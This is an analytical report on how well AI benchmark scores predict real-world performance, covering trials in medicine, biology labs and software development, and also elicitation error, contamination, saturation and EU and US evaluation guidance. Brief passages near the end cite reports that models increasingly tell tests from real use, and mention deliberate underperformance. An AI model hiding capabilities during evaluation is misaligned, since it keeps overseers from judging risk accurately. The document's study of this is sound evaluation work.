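The loss was largest when members of the public had to use the models themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten scenarios describing everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

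The Oxford-led team randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to websites they trusted.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose equally good courses of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models.

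The conversations show where the models' advantage was lost:

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People also did little better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers.

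Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether existing tests would have predicted these results. On 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases a MedQA score above 80% went with a score below 20% for the human participants, and across scenarios the two scores were largely uncorrelated. Part of this could be noise. Tinnitus, for example, had only six questions, and a score near 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points. The comparison also tests whether MedQA predicts which scenarios are hard, and three models are too few to show whether it ranks models correctly.

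Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient did not work much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

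The participants were only imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show this, because the exam provides all the facts at the start.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that also involved physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, where the best models outperform experts.

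The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

That result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

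Other outcomes lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps in the procedures. In an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, which pooled the tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

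Beginners gained much more from models on written and coding tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were "4.16×" as accurate as those with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself roughly tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. Scores on a long-form virology test were similar with and without models. Still, the overall gain shows that models can help users who are inexperienced, which suggests that much of the loss in the laboratory trial came from the physical work. This is tentative, because the two studies differ in more than the setting.

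Hong and colleagues give reasons of both kinds. Laboratory work requires manual skill that text conveys poorly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Beginners may also fail to notice wrong answers. In the cloning task, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and people who used models did not ask for the correct materials more often than the others. Heavier use of the models also did not predict success in cell culture. Repeating the trial with trained laboratory staff would help separate the difficulty of the physical work from the beginners' lack of knowledge.

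The researchers warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models. Newer models built for biology have appeared since the trial, and the researchers expect beginners' ability to get help from models to change as well.

### Do developers work faster?

The best-known result on AI and working speed is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their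 time by 20%.

The trial combined all the causes of a gap between benchmark scores and results in real work. The developers had to write instructions for the model, check its output and meet their projects' standards, and they already had knowledge of the code that the model lacked. The outcome alone cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

In August 2025 METR began a larger repeat with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In February 2026, however, METR (2026) called these data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks on which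 AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Most of these problems would make AI look less helpful than it is, because they remove the people and tasks that AI helps most. For this reason, and because of what participants said in interviews, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, though it could not say by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, which supports the concern about missing tasks.

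### Thirteen models in one experiment

The laboratory and developer trials compare having AI with not having it, so they cannot show whether a higher-scoring model helps more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closer because it tested 13 models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks with one of the models or with none, and experts graded the results out of 7. Merali compared the models by release date and training compute rather than by benchmark score.

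On analytical tasks, work the models did alone improved by about half a grade with every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged over 6. But people using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. The people using models improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

A benchmark that graded the models' work alone would therefore have predicted almost nothing about the quality of what people handed in. But with only 13 models, even a correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.55. A model's strengths can also carry over into people's work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators and 13 models, found that tenfold more computation raised the grades of people's translations by 0.18 standard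 deviations and made the translators 12.3% faster.

In the later experiment, better models did save time, cutting the time per task by about 8% for each year of progress. When Merali measured progress by training computation instead of release date, a tenfold increase cut the time by about 6%, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

### Acceptance rates in the field

GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, offers far more data than any experiment. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), while Cursor had the highest for bug fixes (80.4%). Acceptance differed by 29 percentage points between types of task, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that mostly fixes bugs. *A Task-Level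 Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for documentation than for features and fixes.

With only five agents, a correlation between benchmark scores and pull request acceptance rates would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, even though the data include thousands of pull requests. Some agents can also run on several models, so they have no single score to compare.

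Acceptance also depends on things other than an agent's ability. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 cases by hand and found that only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% resulted from the project's workflow, and the rest had no visible reason. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, found that projects accepted 37% of an agent's fixes if they had never seen the agent and 70% if they had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. Part of that difference may be earned trust, but an agent whose users work on welcoming projects would have a high acceptance rate whatever its ability.

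Comparing agents and people within the same projects removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human-written ones from the same developers.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) is a rare study that compares benchmark scores with field data, in this case for about ten models. The field data show which model's code suggestions developers prefer while they work. Their rank correlation with most fixed benchmarks was at most 0.1, but it was 0.62 with preferences on the coding part of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. With ten models, the 95% intervals are about −0.57 to 0.69 for a correlation of 0.1 and −0.02 to 0.90 for 0.62, so the difference is suggestive at best. A shared method may also explain some of the higher correlation,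 because Copilot Arena and Chatbot Arena both record people's preferences.

### Late-2026 models and a suspension

The newest field data exist because a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. The cutoff began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software tasks, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%.

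Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua concludes that benchmark gains did not really lead to more finished work.

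The suspension data are too weak for that conclusion, because these developers' merge rate had little room to improve. Before Fable 5 came out, only 7.3% of their pull requests were still unmerged after a week. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, a reduction in failures of about 35%. The same reduction in unmerged pull requests would raise the merge rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Developers also used Fable 5 for only part of their work. The share of pull requests that named it was 54 points higher with access than without, which lowers the expected gain to about 1.4 points. Hua's estimate is the same size, so the result is as consistent with the full benchmark gain carrying over to real work as with none of it carrying over.

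Hua's second analysis is more informative. It covers 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points in the following week, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2. About 95% of their pull requests had been merged before the switch, so eliminating a quarter of the failures would have raised the rate by about 1.3 points, which is outside the interval. However, these developers chose when to switch. Subtracting the change among developers who did not switch, and giving each developer equal weight, gives an estimate of 0.0 with an interval from −2.5 to 2.5, which includes a gain of 1.3 points. The number of pull requests merged per week has no upper limit, but its interval, from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise, also includes a useful improvement.

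A merge is also a weak sign of quality in these data. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. METR's maintainers, by contrast, rejected nearly a third of human changes that their projects had once accepted. A better model could save developers an hour or produce cleaner code without changing the merge rate. Hua's own explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a benchmark of harder problems would predict little about their daily work, even if it measured ability perfectly.

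Simple rankings by merge rate can also mislead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, pull requests that named Opus 4.8 had a merge rate of 91.7%, compared with 89.2% for those that named Fable 5, so a public ranking would have put the model with the lower benchmark score first. When Hua compared the two models within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant. Projects where someone other than the developer reviews every change and rejects a fair share would give a better test of whether the model with the higher benchmark score does better work.

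## How much evidence does a decision need, and when must it be renewed?

Buyers and regulators usually have to decide before anyone has run the ideal study, so they need to know which missing evidence matters most. In 1992, the psychometrician Michael Kane proposed a method for this, the argument-based approach to validation. Its users write out each step in the reasoning from a test performance to a decision, list the assumptions behind it, and then test the most doubtful assumption. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. For example, more grades from reliable raters would not show whether the benchmark's tasks resemble the work the AI system will do.

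Kane's usual steps are scoring (from an output to a grade), generalization (from these tasks to others like them), extrapolation (from test tasks to performance outside the test) and the decision. The decision is a separate step because it depends on the consequences of mistakes as well as on what the system can do.

### One score, two decisions

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 66 out of 100 on a benchmark that tests finding and exploiting software flaws. A software company is considering using the model to find flaws in its own code. The model's developer has promised stricter security for any model with a true score of 70 or more, the level at which it thinks a model could seriously help attackers.

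| Step | Choosing a supplier | Ruling out a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The grader is equally strict with every supplier's model | The grader does not reject attacks that work |
| Generalization | The models would rank in the same order on other flaws | The model would stay below 70 on other flaws |
| Extrapolation | The better model on the test finds more flaws in this company's code | A skilled attacker with more time and better tools would get no more out of the model |
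| Decision | The better results are worth the price | The remaining chance of a mistake is acceptable, given the possible harm |

Extrapolation is probably the weakest step for the company, but the company can easily test it by running the leading candidates on some of its own code. The developer's extrapolation is much harder to test, because the developer has to show that the model cannot do something and has only observed that the model did not do it under particular conditions.

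### The error near a threshold

The standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a system's observed and true scores, can be calculated from the reliability:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If the invented benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.20, or about 4.5 points. The model's score is 4 points below the threshold of 70, or 0.89 standard errors. If errors are normally distributed and there is no earlier information about the model, the chance that its true score is above 70 is about 19%. The developer needs a figure for this particular model, which the dependability index doesn't provide because it summarises errors around a pass mark for a whole group of systems. For a fixed threshold, the reliability estimate should also count differences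 in task difficulty and rater strictness as error.

Earlier information can change this chance a lot. If the developer assumes the model comes from a group that averages 50, the high score of 66 looks partly lucky, and the chance falls to about 4%. If comparable new models average 70, the chance is about 21%. Using an average from older, weaker models would therefore make the chance look too low.

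Whether 19% is too high depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous capability than to take unnecessary precautions. If missing one is 20 times as bad, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%. The chance falls below that if the model scores under about 62.5, which is 7.5 points below the threshold.

The company can tolerate much more error. If a rival model scores 70 against the first model's 66, the difference has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and there is a 26% chance that the lower-scoring model is really better. If the prices are equal, the company should still buy the rival. Its expected loss from possibly choosing the worse model is only about 1 point of true score, so further testing may not be worth the money.

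### Evidence about missed capability

These calculations cover only random error. A model may also score too low every time because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and under-elicitation means that the evaluators fell short. If it costs the invented model 5 points, the chances change as follows:

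| Observed score | Chance of danger, random error only | Chance of danger if the score is also 5 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 13% |
| 63 | 6% | 33% |
| 66 | 19% | 59% |

A longer test doesn't solve this problem and can make it harder to notice. If all the random error comes from the choice of tasks, using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. A score of 66 would then seem to imply a 4% chance of danger, but the 5-point shortfall would make the real chance 67%.

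The developer therefore needs evidence about the shortfall itself. It could give the model more time and more attempts until its score stops rising, or ask an outside team to try to beat the score. If the team gets 71, the original 66 was not the model's limit. If the team can't beat 66, that is some evidence of a limit, but how strong it is depends on the team's skill. Reading failed attempts also helps, because some failures may come from refusals or broken tools rather than a lack of ability.

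Britain's AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks, so a method that worked on the last model may fail on the next. Models may also behave differently during tests. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

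The right measurement depends on the decision. Some evaluations count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, would then score 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The 67% is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying and easily tell which attempt worked. A company that will run the model once on each piece of code should use the 20%. It also has little reason to spend weeks perfecting instructions that its own staff will not use, though it should put equal effort into the instructions for each supplier's model.

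Good elicitation uses up tasks that could otherwise count toward the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026, guidance from nine countries and the European Union). As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, scoring only 100 would raise the standard error of a score near 50% from 2.2 to 5 percentage points, so evaluators working near a threshold may need a larger final set.

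### What makes old evidence lapse

Validation evidence applies to the particular test, grader, set-up and kind of system studied. Changing any of these can weaken one of Kane's steps, even if the benchmark's name stays the same.

| What has changed | Step at risk | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items have entered training data | Generalization | Compare scores on old items and newly written ones of equal difficulty |
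| Leading systems score near the maximum | Generalization | See whether the gaps between them exceed their error |
| Developers train for the test | Extrapolation | Compare new systems' scores with their results at real work |
| A new model judge does the grading | Scoring | Have both judges and some people grade the same outputs |
| Systems get new tools or more time to reason | Extrapolation | Rerun older systems under the new settings |

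Replacing a judge can change scores even if the new judge is better. The judge in the office framework passed 62% of a system's replies when 60% were good. A replacement that passed as many good replies but half as many bad ones would pass 58%. Anyone who compared the two figures would think the system had become worse.

New tools cause the same difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software models use to attempt the benchmark's tasks. A model tested after the upgrade may beat one tested earlier partly because of the new software.

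Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, usually raises scores. It can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model, but when a score is used to decide whether a model is dangerous, contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger. Scores come out too low when testing fails to draw out a model's full ability (under-elicitation) or when graders reject correct work, and these errors make a missed danger more likely.

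### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model's score with the fifth-best:

saturation index = e^(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

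The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced each benchmark's number of questions with its square root. For a 500-question benchmark where the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%, this gives a high saturation index of 0.85, while using all 500 questions gives a low one of 0.02. When they tried the full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

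The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models are stuck at 40% would also count as saturated. That benchmark may become useful again when models improve.

The evidence on causes is limited:

- **Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those released in the past 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression with other properties included, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.
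- **Size.** Larger benchmarks were less saturated. The formula partly guarantees this, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.
- **Secrecy.** Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and reject the idea that hidden tests last longer. Only four of the 60 were private, though. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the 95% interval for private benchmarks in general would have reached 60%.

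A buyer can still use a saturated test as a minimum standard, but not to choose among the leading models. A developer can't use a near-perfect score to rule out danger, and needs a harder test or a study of what people can do with the model.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning a benchmark the company had helped create. OpenAI had used the benchmark to report progress, and it calls tracking coding capabilities an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

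The first reason is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the task description. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

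OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The maintainer reviews had shown that the benchmark's tests also accept code that projects would reject, so its scores can be too high as well as too low.

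The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months.

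OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. The audit supports dropping the benchmark for comparisons between leading models, but OpenAI's conclusion goes beyond the published evidence because OpenAI does not say how many problems each model had memorised or how many points this added.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, close to the best score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI dropped it. SWE-Bench Pro may soon need the same audit as SWE-bench Verified.

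### What official texts ask of evaluators

US guidance is voluntary and unfinished. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on it and still cites the draft version.

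The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to state their purpose first, and to document whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. They should check for saturation and contamination, grade every model the same way, compare model judges with human judges on a representative sample, and report effort settings and uncertainty. This guidance covers much of Kane's first two steps and part of the third, but it leaves out how to interpret results, so it gives little help with the decision.

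NIST has also begun a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own goals. Such an assessment is closer to what a buyer needs than a general benchmark.

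The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more concerned with dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. For their full risk assessments, signatories commit to the following:

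- Evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", including internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility.
- Elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage and how people are expected to use the model. It must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.
- Decisions about acceptable risk must include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements and the past accuracy of similar assessments.
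- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions.

These provisions set no minimum reliability and no size for the safety margin, so two companies could follow them and set very different thresholds. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that could make the first item's three requirements more specific, but they are only suggestions.

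The Code is more specific about renewal. A company must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In its report on each model, the company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The developer in the invented example could list a new tool that raises the model's score by 3 points, or an outside team that gets a score above 66.

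Saturation becomes a regulatory problem under one exception in the Code, which lets a company skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If both models score near the maximum, the new one could be much more capable and still meet that condition. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide enough margin for measurement error, but a company would also have to show that its benchmarks can still distinguish the two models.
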